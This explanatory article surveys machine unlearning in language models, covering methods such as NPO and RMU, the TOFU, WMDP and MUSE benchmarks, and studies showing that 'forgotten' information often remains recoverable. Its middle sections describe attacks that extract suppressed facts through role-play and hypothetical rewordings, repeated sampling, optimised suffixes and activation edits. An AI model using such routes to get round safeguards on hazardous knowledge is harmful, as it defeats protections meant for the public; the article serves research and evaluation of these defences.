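# How machine unlearning fails, and how to categorise the failures

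## What is machine unlearning meant to achieve, and how do the main methods work?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer carries certain data, knowledge or abilities, without retraining it from scratch. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term in 2015, and early work mostly dealt with classifiers, models that sort inputs under labels. Much of the research now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. A model stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into a prediction. It rarely stores a fact in a single place among those weights, so a developer cannot delete the fact like a row in a database.

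Privacy was the first motive for unlearning. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation contains a "right to be forgotten". In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) interpret it, together with California's consumer privacy law, as requiring developers to delete information in training samples when users ask. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) describe the typical person making such a request as a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. They doubt that forgetting has a clear meaning for a former president, who appears in countless documents. Copyright is a second motive, because models can reproduce passages from books they were trained on. The field's standard example is the Harry Potter novels.

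Unlearning was later given a different task, removing hazardous knowledge. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can get round refusals with jailbreaks, inputs designed to defeat that training. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before offering it to the public, so that users could not extract it even with a successful jailbreak. They accepted that this would also hurt defenders, especially in cybersecurity, and suggested that approved researchers keep access to the unrestricted model.

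The obvious way to meet any of these demands is to remove the data and retrain the model from scratch. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 180 papers, calls this too expensive to be practical for large models. Outside auditors also lack access to the proprietary training data. An exact method called SISA requires less retraining. The developer splits the data into parts, saves copies of the model during training, and restarts from a copy that was not trained on the item to be removed. This guarantees that the item has no influence on the resulting model. But SISA needs storage for all the copies and must be set up before training begins, so it can't be used on a model that already exists. Most methods therefore adjust the finished model to approximate the result of retraining.

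The forget set contains the examples a developer gives an unlearning method to show what the model should forget. The retain set contains examples of what the model should still know afterwards. Strictly defined, it is all the rest of the training data, but in practice it is often a small sample of that data or some general text used in its place. The retrained reference is a model trained from scratch without the forget set, and it is the standard for what forgetting should look like.

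### Two goals under one name

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers have been using one word for two different problems. Untraining removes the influence of particular training examples. Concept unlearning removes a whole body of knowledge or a behaviour, of which the forget set is only a sample. (They reserve the bare word "unlearning" for this second goal, which is awkward when the whole field goes by that name.)

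The standard formal definition of untraining compares the distributions of models that retraining and unlearning could produce. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so retraining can produce different models, as can any randomised unlearning method. For any set R of possible weights, the probability that retraining produces weights in R must be at most e^ε times the probability that unlearning does, plus a small δ, and the same must hold with retraining and unlearning swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical.

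A model can pass this test perfectly and still answer questions about the forget set, because the retrained reference may also answer them by generalising from similar data. Unlearning only has to remove the extra knowledge that came from training on the forget set itself.

How much extra there is depends on memorisation, which Triantafillou and colleagues measure with an existing score: the probability that a model predicts an example's label when the example was in its training data, minus the probability when it was left out. In their illustration, a photograph of a cat labelled "chair" scores high because a model will predict that label only if it was trained on that photograph. An ordinary, correctly labelled cat scores close to zero because the model can learn to label it from the other cat photographs.

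Suppose a developer's forget set is fifty unremarkable passages on a dangerous area of virology, out of several thousand in the training data. Untraining should barely change the model, because a model trained without those fifty would have learned the same virology from the thousands that remain. Concept unlearning requires a large change with the same forget set, because its reference is a model trained on none of the several thousand passages. The two goals coincide only when the forget set contains every training example of the concept (barring an odd case that Triantafillou and colleagues do not expect in practice).

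Confusing untraining with concept unlearning causes practical problems. In work on corrupted training data that Triantafillou and colleagues cite, Goel and colleagues (2024) found that methods built for untraining failed badly when the forget set contained only the part of the corruption that the developer had discovered. The two goals also call for different tests. Membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given example was in the training data, suits untraining. It can mislead for concept unlearning, because the fifty passages may leave no detectable trace while the virology knowledge remains in the model.

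The definition of concept unlearning, which its proposers call a sketch, assumes that someone could in principle list the training examples behind a concept. There is no natural list for a general capability such as detecting edges in an image. Researchers also often do not know what was in a large pretrained language model's training data, so the forget set they use may never have been part of it.

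A separate distinction is between removal and suppression. Removal changes the model so that the information can no longer be recovered from it. If a user supplies the missing fact in a prompt and the model repeats it, that does not count as recovery. Suppression stops the model from expressing information it still holds, and is common. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question about a person may have undergone either, and the reply alone does not show which.

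Suppression is enough for some purposes. A company that runs a model on its own servers can use it to stop the model from reproducing a novel, provided the suppression still works when users try to get around it. Suppression is less reliable when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then download and modify them.

### How the methods work

Methods that alter the weights nearly all share one template, which Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write as

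minimise ℓ_f + λ·ℓ_r

where ℓ_f is a loss on the forget set, ℓ_r a loss on the retain set, and λ sets how much the second counts against the first. A loss is a number that measures error; training computes its gradient, the direction in which each weight would have to move to change it, and takes many small steps downhill. What distinguishes the methods is mainly the forget loss. Fan and colleagues sort twelve of them into families on that basis. Divergence-driven methods push the model's predictions on the forget set away from those of the original model. Representation-misalignment methods disturb its internal activity. Rejection-based methods train it to decline.

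Gradient ascent is the oldest and simplest of the divergence-driven methods. Ordinary training minimises −log π_θ(y|x), where π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to the answer y after the question x. Gradient ascent flips the sign and minimises

L_GA = E[log π_θ(y|x)]

averaged over the forget set, so that every step makes the original answer less likely. The hope is that climbing the loss will undo the descent that put the information there. But a logarithm has no floor: as the probability goes towards zero, the loss goes to minus infinity, and there is always more to gain. Zhang and colleagues show the effect in a simple classifier, where an example that the model has already ceased to predict still produces a gradient of constant size. Left running, gradient ascent can wreck the whole model.

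Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering the ordinary loss on the retain set, which penalises updates that damage general ability. A common variant replaces the retain loss with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's predictions and the original's on retain text. In both forms, the developer has to choose λ, the weight that balances the two terms, and the forget term still has no lower bound.

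Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, changes the forget term. Zhang and colleagues took it from direct preference optimisation, a technique that trains a model on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. In unlearning there is a rejected answer, the one to forget, and no preferred one, so they dropped that half of the formula. What remains is

L_NPO = (2/β)·E[log(1 + (π_θ/π_ref)^β)]

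with π_ref the original model's probability for the same answer and β a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. With β = 1 and natural logarithms it starts at 2·log 2, about 1.39, and by the time the probability of the answer has dropped to a tenth of its original value it stands at 0.19, with very little left to gain.

The gradient makes the same point more directly. Write r for the ratio π_θ/π_ref. NPO's gradient on each example is the gradient of gradient ascent times the weight

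2r^β/(1 + r^β)

At the start the two models are the same, so r = 1 and the weight is 2/2 = 1. The first step is therefore exactly a step of gradient ascent. When the answer's probability has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, r = 0.1, and with β = 1 the weight is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. The weight shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. A smaller β makes it shrink more slowly, and as β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

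| Answer's probability, relative to the original model | Weight in gradient ascent | Weight in NPO, β = 0.1 | Weight in NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.02 |

Zhang and colleagues proved that in logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. It is uncertain how far the proof carries over to language models, though the paper's experiments were consistent with it.

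Because the weight depends on how far the probability has fallen relative to the original model, it can shrink while the model still sometimes gives the answer. If the original model gave a short answer with probability 0.9, the probability at r = 0.1 is still 0.09, or about one time in eleven, but the push is already below a fifth of its full strength. A long answer can reach r = 0.1 through small changes to each token, because its probability is the product of the token probabilities. For a twenty-token answer, a drop of about 11 per cent in each is enough. SimNPO, a later variant in Fan and colleagues' list, leaves out the original model and divides the log-probability by the answer's length.

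NPO also acts only on the exact wording of the answers in the forget set. Making one sentence less likely makes others more likely, and some of those may be paraphrases. Work that Triantafillou and colleagues discuss found that after gradient ascent or NPO, models stopped producing the target text but still produced sentences with the same meaning. This is clearly a failure of concept unlearning. NPO was meant only to match a retrained model, however, and whether this is a failure of untraining depends on whether the retrained reference produces the paraphrases too.

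Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works in a different place. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which turns its input into a long list of numbers, the activations, and passes it upward. RMU picks one layer and gives it two kinds of training signal. On forget text the loss is

‖M_θ(x) − c·u‖²

the squared distance between the activations M_θ(x) and a fixed target, where u is a random direction of length one and c a constant that makes the target large. On retain text it is

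‖M_θ(x) − M_ref(x)‖²

the squared distance from the activations that the original model would have had. As *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* explains, the method draws u once, before training, and never changes it. The components of u come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, according to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), so the target means nothing in particular. Hazardous text should therefore reach the upper layers as something close to noise, while ordinary text passes through as before. No term in the loss mentions any answer, right or wrong.

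One version of Li and colleagues' *The WMDP Benchmark* describes RMU's predecessor, CUT, which steers the activations in a chosen direction instead of a random one. To find the direction, CUT takes the original model's activations when a prompt describes it as a novice in a hazardous topic and subtracts its activations when a prompt describes it as an expert. The loss is computed at a single layer, and training updates only that layer and the two below it, which saves a lot of memory. The conference version of the paper presents RMU, with its random vector, which later work adopted. The choices of which layer to target and which layers to update still need tuning, as *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) notes of its own implementation.

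Rejection-based methods have the clearest aim, which is to make the model decline to answer. The simplest keeps the forget set's questions, replaces the answers with variants of "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model on these pairs. Direct preference optimisation can also be used, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. Because these methods train the model to respond differently, they seem more likely to suppress the information than to remove it, although the loss alone does not prove this. The same caution applies to the other families of methods. No loss described so far measures whether someone could still extract the information. None includes a comparison with the retrained reference model either, because a developer who had that model would not need the unlearning method.

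Prompt-based methods leave the weights unchanged. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them with four methods that change the model. In-context unlearning (ICUL) puts worked examples before the user's question. These give correct answers to some retain questions and a wrong answer to the question that the model should no longer get right. ICUL takes little compute, but the target has to appear explicitly in the prompt, and the model's context length limits how many targets fit. Soft prompting for unlearning (SPUL) keeps the model frozen and learns a few vectors that go in front of every input, using a forget loss and a retain loss much like those above. Anyone who holds the weights can leave out either kind of prefix, so by the definitions above these methods can only suppress. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison, even the suppression weakened as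 the forget set grew, and resemblance to the retrained reference fell to almost nothing.

### The three standard benchmarks

TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, avoids the problem of unknown training data by using invented data. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all 4,000 pairs, then use an unlearning method to try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1, 5 or 10 per cent). The data set is small enough that they can also retrain a model without those authors as a reference. They test the result on four sets of questions, each further from the target than the last: the forgotten authors, the remaining invented ones, real authors, and general facts about the world.

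The central score, forget quality, is based on Maini and colleagues' truth ratio. For each question, this is the average probability of several false answers divided by the probability of a reworded true one, with a correction for length. A statistical test then compares the spread of these ratios in the unlearned model with the spread in the retrained reference, and forget quality is the test's p-value. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. That is lenient, since a high p-value means only that the test found no difference, and the test uses just 40 questions when the model has to forget only 2 authors. However, a model that has broken down into gibberish does score badly, because the reference still writes fluently and only gets the facts wrong. This probably explains Zhang and colleagues' odd finding that giving more weight to the retain loss at first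 improved forgetting as well. They suspect that the retain loss preserved the form of the answers while NPO removed the facts.

TOFU scores methods on untraining. Its forget set contains everything the model ever read about the chosen authors, so for those authors the two goals are nearly the same. TOFU therefore barely tests whether a method can generalise from a sample to the rest of a subject. Even so, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models.

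WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests models for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with multiple-choice questions, 3,668 of them in the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark*. To avoid publishing dangerous information, experts wrote questions about precursors to the hazardous knowledge, closely related topics and components of it, then removed anything sensitive. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent. An unlearning method should lower a model's score towards that level without lowering its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. In Li and colleagues' experiments with CUT, the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, fell from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent on the biology questions and from 58.5 to 57.0 per cent on MMLU.

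The unlearning method is not given the WMDP questions. It has to generalise from a forget set of papers and documents on the same subjects, which makes WMDP a test of concept unlearning. There is no retrained reference, because nobody is going to train a large model again without the relevant biology just for comparison. The usual retain set is Wikitext, which consists of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also gathered retain sets on ordinary biology and computing, but found that CUT worked better with text quite unlike the forget set, since training on similar text tended to restore the hazardous knowledge. Later work such as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also uses subject papers, Wikitext and MMLU. As a result, nothing in the training signal protects adjacent knowledge, meaning harmless biology closely related to the target.

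Li and colleagues say that a low WMDP score suggests the model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a high score does not make it dangerous, because building a weapon takes more than answering questions. After unlearning, a low score is weaker evidence that the knowledge is missing, because it could also have been suppressed. Fan and colleagues prefer WMDP to TOFU and MUSE because it tests knowledge the model gained in its original training. TOFU and MUSE require researchers to train the target knowledge in first, which can itself lower the model's general ability before unlearning begins.

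MUSE, the third of the standard benchmarks, uses real texts (news articles and the Harry Potter books) and evaluates unlearning on six criteria. Three of them test whether the model can still reproduce passages word for word, whether it can still answer questions about their content, and whether membership inference can still detect that they were in the training data. To create the questions, *MUSE* (2024) had GPT-4 read an excerpt and write a question with a short answer copied exactly from it. GPT-4 was instructed to write questions that common knowledge alone would not be enough to answer.

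MUSE fits untraining best because its forget set consists of specific documents that someone might ask a company to remove. Its tests for verbatim text and for membership belong to that goal. The questions about content are harder to assign to one goal. A model that had never been trained on a Harry Potter novel could still answer many questions about the plot from reviews and encyclopaedias, so untraining allows a model to answer them too. A developer who wants every such question to fail wants concept unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues use MUSE to argue that whether a method should satisfy all the criteria at once depends on which problem it is meant to solve, and they complain that researchers seldom state this in their papers.

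## Is the information gone, or only missing from the expected answers?

An unlearning benchmark usually asks the model each question once, in fixed wording, which is not enough to tell whether the information was removed or only suppressed. Researchers can try to find out by asking in other ways and checking whether the information comes back, or by searching the model's activations and weights for traces of it.

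### Asking differently

In August 2026, Gupta and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested whether forgetting on TOFU holds when the questions change. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with about three billion weights, on the benchmark's fictitious authors. Of the methods they compared, they attacked only the four that change the model, because the two prompt-based ones had already done badly on the ordinary test. The four were NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO. AltPO makes the true answer less likely and plausible alternatives more likely.

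The attack covered 40 questions about two authors. A separate language model rewrote each question in eight styles, including role-play, appeals to authority, hypotheticals and multiple choice, and tried again when a version failed. Another model, fine-tuned on TOFU, scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed. Gupta and colleagues counted any score above 0.2 as a leak.

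| Method | Forget quality | Leaks, all eight styles | Leaks, nearly plain questions | Leaks, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 77.5% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 80.0% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 82.5% | 70.0% |

The paper's "unprotected" base model, which had undergone no unlearning, leaked in 87.5 per cent of cases. Three methods with forget quality above 0.91 reduced that rate by only 12 to 15 percentage points.

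The nearly plain questions produced leaks about as often as the elaborate ones, so clever wording explains little of this result. The change of measure may explain more, because forget quality compares the probabilities of prepared answers and doesn't examine what the model writes. Gupta and colleagues give no leakage rate for the original English questions, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the attack and how much from the new scoring.

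They also did not score a model that had never been trained on the two authors. This is a serious omission, because some of the answers are easy to guess. The paper's main example of a leak is a correct answer from SimNPO's model that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A model with no training data about him could probably get that from his surname. They counted another response as a leak because it gave his gender as male. They could have made the comparison, since calculating forget quality already requires results from a model trained without the forgotten authors.

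The 87.5 per cent is also ambiguous, because the paper does not specify whether the base model had been trained on the authors. The context suggests that it had, which would make the figure a ceiling. If the base model was the original Llama, 87.5 per cent would be the score of a model with no information about them.

Some of the leaks are clearly real, because they are too specific to be guesses. After NPO, one response reproduced a 27-word sentence about an author's parents exactly as it appears in the reference answer. After AltPO, another correctly named the literary prize that an author had won. The pattern of leaks also counts against guessing as the main explanation. Questions that are easy to guess should have leaked from all four unlearned models, but the questions that leaked most were mostly different for each model (the correlations between methods ran from −0.02 to 0.29). However,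 an erratic judge would also produce low correlations, and there are signs that the judge was erratic.

One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand without seeing the scores and agreed with the judge on seven. The judge had counted seven of the ten as leaks, but two of those contained only false information. One of those two scored 0.739 even though it said the author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. Eleven of the fourteen words in the reference answer appear in the same order in the false one, because both repeat the wording of the question. This also weakens the paper's other check on the judge, a correlation of 0.924 with a measure of word overlap, since overlap with the reference comes partly from repeating the question. The judge also made the opposite mistake, giving 0.190 to a response that stated the correct answer.

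Gupta and colleagues also asked the models the 40 questions in seven other languages, without any attack, and counted 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95 per cent) as leaks. The rate was 10 per cent in German for all four methods and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. These low rates do not show that the information is inaccessible in those languages, because the test used word overlap instead of the judge. The researchers warn against comparing the overlap and judge rates directly. If the models replied in the language of the question and the reference answers were in English, overlap would miss most correct replies, especially those in a different script.

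*Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a Microsoft Research post of 30 November by the same researchers, describes the result as a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery. It presents the same study, so it is not separate confirmation. The experiment shows that a model can have high forget quality and still recite forgotten answers. The leakage percentages, which come from one small model and two fictitious people, are much less certain.

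### Leaving out the name

TOFU's questions normally name the author. The benchmark *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, November 2026) removes the name, so the model has to work out who the question is about. Each item gives one fact about "the subject" and four other facts as options, one of which is about the same person. For example, if the question describes the founder of Blue Origin, the right option is the one about the founder of Amazon.

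The facts come from Wikipedia articles about people in technology, tennis and acting, as the articles stood on 1 January 2023. Maharjan and Liu ranked the people by popularity and kept the top and bottom tenths. In early versions of the test, models used shortcuts, either matching pronouns or ruling out someone from the wrong era. The final version replaces the pronouns and takes its wrong options from people of the same gender whose dates are within 25 years of the subject's.

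Leaving out the name makes the task harder even for a model that has not undergone unlearning. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 77.6 to 56.9 per cent on lesser-known actors, but only from 96.8 to 95.4 per cent on famous ones. A wrong answer on ShadowBench is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing. Right answers are better evidence that it remains, as long as the model could not have reached them some other way.

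In their main unlearning experiment, Maharjan and Liu tried to make models forget Elon Musk. They generated 300 questions and answers that named him and used them as the forget set for gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO. They then tested the models on items that the original model had solved by identifying Musk, so the original model's score was necessarily 100 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent.

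Qwen3-8B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, still got 58 to 69 per cent of these items right after unlearning. Musk's name appeared in its reasoning in 90 to 94 per cent of cases even though the prompt did not contain it, so the information probably had not been removed. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored lower, at 35 to 40 per cent, but it had also become much worse at everything else. Its accuracy on similar items about other people fell from 100 per cent to between 37 and 52.

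Qwen had a similar but milder problem. Its accuracy on other people dropped to between 74 and 77 per cent, so much of the decline on Musk was general damage. It is also doubtful that the methods succeeded on the ordinary test, so Maharjan and Liu's phrase "illusion of forgetting" doesn't fit these models well. They selected versions of the model that no longer produced Musk's name in response to direct questions, and the correct answers had become far less probable. But after gradient ascent and gradient difference, word overlap with those answers had hardly changed, from 0.31 to 0.27 and 0.28. NPO lowered it to 0.11, but also lowered the overlap on questions about other people by nearly as much, from 0.27 to 0.10.

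Maharjan and Liu then applied NPO to people from all three fields and both levels of fame. They found two patterns:

| Person | Right answers after unlearning | Reasoning that contains the name |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, famous | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Tennis, famous | 79.0% | 74.0% |
| Acting, famous | 36.6% | 76.7% |
| Technology, obscure | 90.0% | 0% |
| Tennis, obscure | 60.0% | 0% |
| Acting, obscure | 62.5% | 0% |

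For famous people, the model wrote the name and used it to connect the two facts. For obscure people, it never wrote the name but still usually chose the right option. Maharjan and Liu infer that the weights link an obscure person's attributes directly. They consider this the greater privacy risk because a filter that scans the output for the forgotten name would not detect the leak.

The evidence for the first route is better. As a check, the researchers took 50 items that Qwen had answered correctly and told it not to mention the subject's name while reasoning. Accuracy fell to 63 per cent, which suggests that Qwen had relied partly on the name, although the instruction itself may have disrupted its reasoning. Accuracy was still well above chance.

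The whole benchmark has on average only 8 to 11 items for each obscure person, so 90 per cent may mean nine right answers out of ten. There is also no comparison with a model that never learned about the person. Such a model might still match two facts because they fit the same kind of career or the same country. Until someone tests such a model, the direct link between attributes remains a plausible guess.

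### Asking more than once

A language model can give different answers to the same question because, at each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Evaluators often use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so returns the same answer every time. Chatbots normally sample from the probabilities instead, so a less likely answer can appear.

If the forgotten answer has probability p each time, and the samples are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in k samples is

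1 − (1 − p)^k

If p = 0.02, a single sample has a 2 per cent chance of revealing the answer. The chance of seeing it at least once rises to 18 per cent with ten samples, 51 per cent with 35, and 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent, with 100. Greedy decoding could miss the answer however many times it is run. This matters for a method like NPO, whose updates in the earlier example had lost most of their strength while a short answer still had a probability of 9 per cent. Ten samples would reveal that answer 61 per cent of the time.

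Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) turned this into a measure in *Leak@k*. They draw k answers to each question, score each one for leakage, take the highest score, and average this maximum over repeated draws. On TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, they found that models which appeared to have forgotten information under greedy decoding regularly leaked it under ordinary sampling, with nearly all the unlearning methods they tried. This required no rewording or jailbreak, so a user could expose the same leakage by regenerating the answer enough times.

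A high leak@k is more serious for some kinds of information than for others. Someone who collects 100 answers, two of them correct, still has to identify those two. That is easy if the information can be checked, as with a password or a passage from a book that the person partly knows. It can also be easy when the wrong answers all differ and the right one recurs. But if the model has learned to give one convincing false answer most of the time, the correct answer will be hard to pick out.

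Repeated sampling can also make guessing look like retained information. On a four-option question, a model guessing at random has a 94 per cent chance of choosing the right option at least once in ten attempts. An unlearned model's leak@k is therefore most informative when compared with that of a retrained reference model given the same questions and the same number of attempts. When the answer is a long, specific sentence, a retrained model would almost never produce it by luck, so a single appearance in the unlearned model's output is good evidence that the information survived.

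### Looking inside the model

Questioning a model can't prove that information is gone, because the next question might bring it out. This is the main reason for examining the model's internals, which researchers do in several ways.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of a model whose weights stay fixed. If the probe can predict an image's class, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form. Similarity measures compare the patterns of activations that two models produce for the same inputs. A common one is centred kernel alignment (CKA), where a score of 1 means the patterns match exactly. Other techniques examine the weights directly.

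The best comparisons come from image classifiers, because they are small enough to retrain many times. In June 2026, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, examined classifiers that had supposedly forgotten a whole class of images. They first gave a short proof that correct outputs are not enough. Suppose the last step of the classifier multiplies its activations h by a matrix W, and that z is a non-zero vector for which Wz = 0. Then

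W(h + z) = Wh + Wz = Wh

When a model's activations contain more numbers than there are classes, there is always a vector z that can be added to the activations of every forgotten image without changing any output. The proof, which the paper calls modest, shows only that activations can change while outputs stay the same.

In their main experiment, they made a ResNet-18 network forget the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They also trained ten models without the aeroplanes, from different random starts, to see how much retrained models differ from one another. An eleventh model trained this way served as a control. The table shows the control (the retrained model), the original model and five of the unlearned models.

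| Model | Accuracy on aeroplanes | Probe accuracy on aeroplanes | CKA with retrained models, on aeroplanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 0.58 |
| Retrained | 0% | 45.1% | 0.80 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 0.52 |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 0.60 |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 70.2% | 0.63 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 0.09 |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% | 0.63 |

All five unlearned models appeared from their outputs to have forgotten aeroplanes, and they kept at least 96 per cent accuracy on the other classes. But none resembled the retrained models internally. Pairs of retrained models had CKA scores of about 0.78 to 0.84, and every unlearned model scored lower. Yong and colleagues tested seven methods on six such measures. All seven were outside the retrained models' range on every measure, except that POUR-P's result was inconclusive on two. The control was within the range on five and inconclusive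 on one. Similar mismatches appeared on larger image sets and in other networks, although the researchers had only one retrained model for comparison there.

Unlearning shifted the average activation on aeroplanes in roughly the same direction as retraining did, but on the other images the two directions often differed, and for SCRUB and SSD they were partly opposed. The methods had disturbed the models' representations of images they were supposed to leave alone, even where accuracy stayed high.

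A mismatch with retraining does not necessarily mean that knowledge remains, though. Amnesiac scored 0.09, much lower than the original model, which had forgotten nothing, because the method had produced activations unlike those of either the original or the retrained models. POUR-P had about the highest similarity to the retrained models, but the probe recovered aeroplanes from it more often than from any other unlearned model. SCRUB did almost perfectly on the probe but poorly on CKA. The two measures would therefore rank the methods quite differently.

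The retrained model's 45.1 per cent is the most useful number in the table, and it is well above the 10 per cent or so that guessing among ten classes would give. The model was retrained without any photographs labelled as aeroplanes, yet a probe could identify nearly half of the aeroplanes from its activations, probably because features that help with birds and ships also respond to wings and open backgrounds. The probe was trained on labelled aeroplanes, so it supplied the link between features and class that the model lacked.

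Researchers may therefore be able to decode information that the model cannot use. A probe shows that a pattern is present in the activations, but not that any later part of the network uses it or that a user could get at it. The probe found aeroplanes in the Amnesiac model's activations three times out of four, yet the model failed to recover the class in any of three runs when Yong and colleagues trained it further on five aeroplane photographs. The SSD model recovered the class sooner than the retrained models did. Further training is a separate test with its own complications, but here it agreed with the probe for SSD and contradicted it for Amnesiac.

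### Measuring scatter in language models

Retraining a language model ten times to produce references is too expensive, so the equivalent tests for language models are less direct. In *The Geometry of Ignorance* (November 2026), Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues proposed detecting knowledge from the activations alone, without running any attacks. They put a question about a named subject through the model, then the same question with the identity removed, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. The difference should reflect what the name adds. Across many questions, the differences should point in the same direction if the model contains information about the subject, and scatter if it doesn't.

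One of their measures divides the questions into ten batches, finds the average direction for each batch and calculates the squared distances between the directions. For two vectors a and b of length one, that distance is

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. It is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles. The researchers compared 96 questions about Harry Potter, which most models know well, with 100 about TOFU's invented authors. In all ten models that they tested, with 7 to 14 billion weights, the differences for TOFU were more scattered. The average gap was 1.20 on this scale, which is very large.

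It is less clear that the gap measures knowledge. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so 100 questions cover at least five unrelated people, while the Harry Potter questions are all about one fictional world. Some of the scatter may come from asking about several subjects. The test also compares a famous name with names that no model had seen. A harder and more relevant test would use a familiar name about which the model has lost particular facts.

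Peleg and colleagues next asked whether scatter predicts how easily someone can recover knowledge after unlearning. They applied five methods to three models and three subjects (Harry Potter, Star Wars and William Shakespeare), then ran four kinds of attack on the results. About 45 runs gave complete data. The link between scatter and recovery was moderate and changed direction with the attack:

- More scatter went with less recovery when the attacker put examples in the prompt (a correlation of −0.51).
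- More scatter went with more recovery when the attacker used an automatically optimised suffix (+0.45) or altered the activations directly (+0.48), each with a different measure of scatter.
- No measure reliably predicted the results of membership inference.

A correlation of 0.5 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the rankings. The change of sign is a bigger obstacle to using the method as an audit, because the same reading could indicate lower vulnerability to one attack and higher vulnerability to another. Scatter was also most consistent at predicting the results of an attack that had almost no effect on average, for any method or model. Peleg and colleagues report much stronger correlations at single layers, up to −0.89, but these come from 11 to 15 runs and a search across every layer.

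After gradient ascent, Llama-3-8B's answers about the forgotten subject had no overlap with the correct ones, but two of the scatter measures were nearly the same as before unlearning. This pattern would be expected if the information were suppressed. RMU, which targets the activations, changed the scatter more. The researchers acknowledge that they have no true standard to check against without a retrained reference model.

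### Finding the weights that carry a fact

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined the weights in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, a group of neurons whose combined output can be written as

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Each neuron has its own v, a fixed list of numbers stored in the weights, and its own m, which depends on the input and sets how strongly the neuron contributes. Because the block's output feeds into the prediction of the next token, researchers can convert a single v into scores for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens have no clear connection for most neurons, but for a few they clearly belong together, such as the names of characters and places from the same series of novels. Hong and colleagues call the v of such a neuron a concept vector.

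Researchers collected concept vectors for hundreds of common concepts in two open models, applied existing unlearning methods, and found that the vectors had barely changed. The methods had mostly reduced how much the model used the vectors when answering. In the formula, m shrank while v stayed nearly the same. When the researchers damaged the vectors directly, the model lost the associated knowledge and became harder to jailbreak.

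That last step gives the study an advantage over a probe. Damaging the vector and watching the answers fail shows that the model was relying on it, while the readable tokens show only that it contains something about the concept. The study's method works only for concepts that have such a vector. It would miss knowledge spread thinly over thousands of neurons, and an unlearning method may have removed information stored elsewhere even if the concept vector is unchanged.

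Unlearning can suppress an answer by turning down the neurons that carry it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe another way in *Erase or Hide?*. They estimated how much each neuron raises or lowers the probability of the target answer, before and after unlearning. Widely used methods left much of the positive contribution in place, but cancelled it out by giving existing neurons strong negative contributions. The researchers call these neurons "spurious unlearning neurons".

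A simplified case shows why this can happen. Suppose the score for an answer is the sum of contributions from ten neurons. Two of them carry the answer and contribute 3 each, and the other eight contribute nothing, so the score is 6. If an unlearning method brings the score down to 0 by lowering every neuron's contribution by the same amount, each one falls by 0.6. The first two now contribute 2.4 each, or 4.8 together, and the other eight contribute −0.6 each, or −4.8 together. The answer no longer appears in the output, but the two neurons that carried it keep 80 per cent of their strength.

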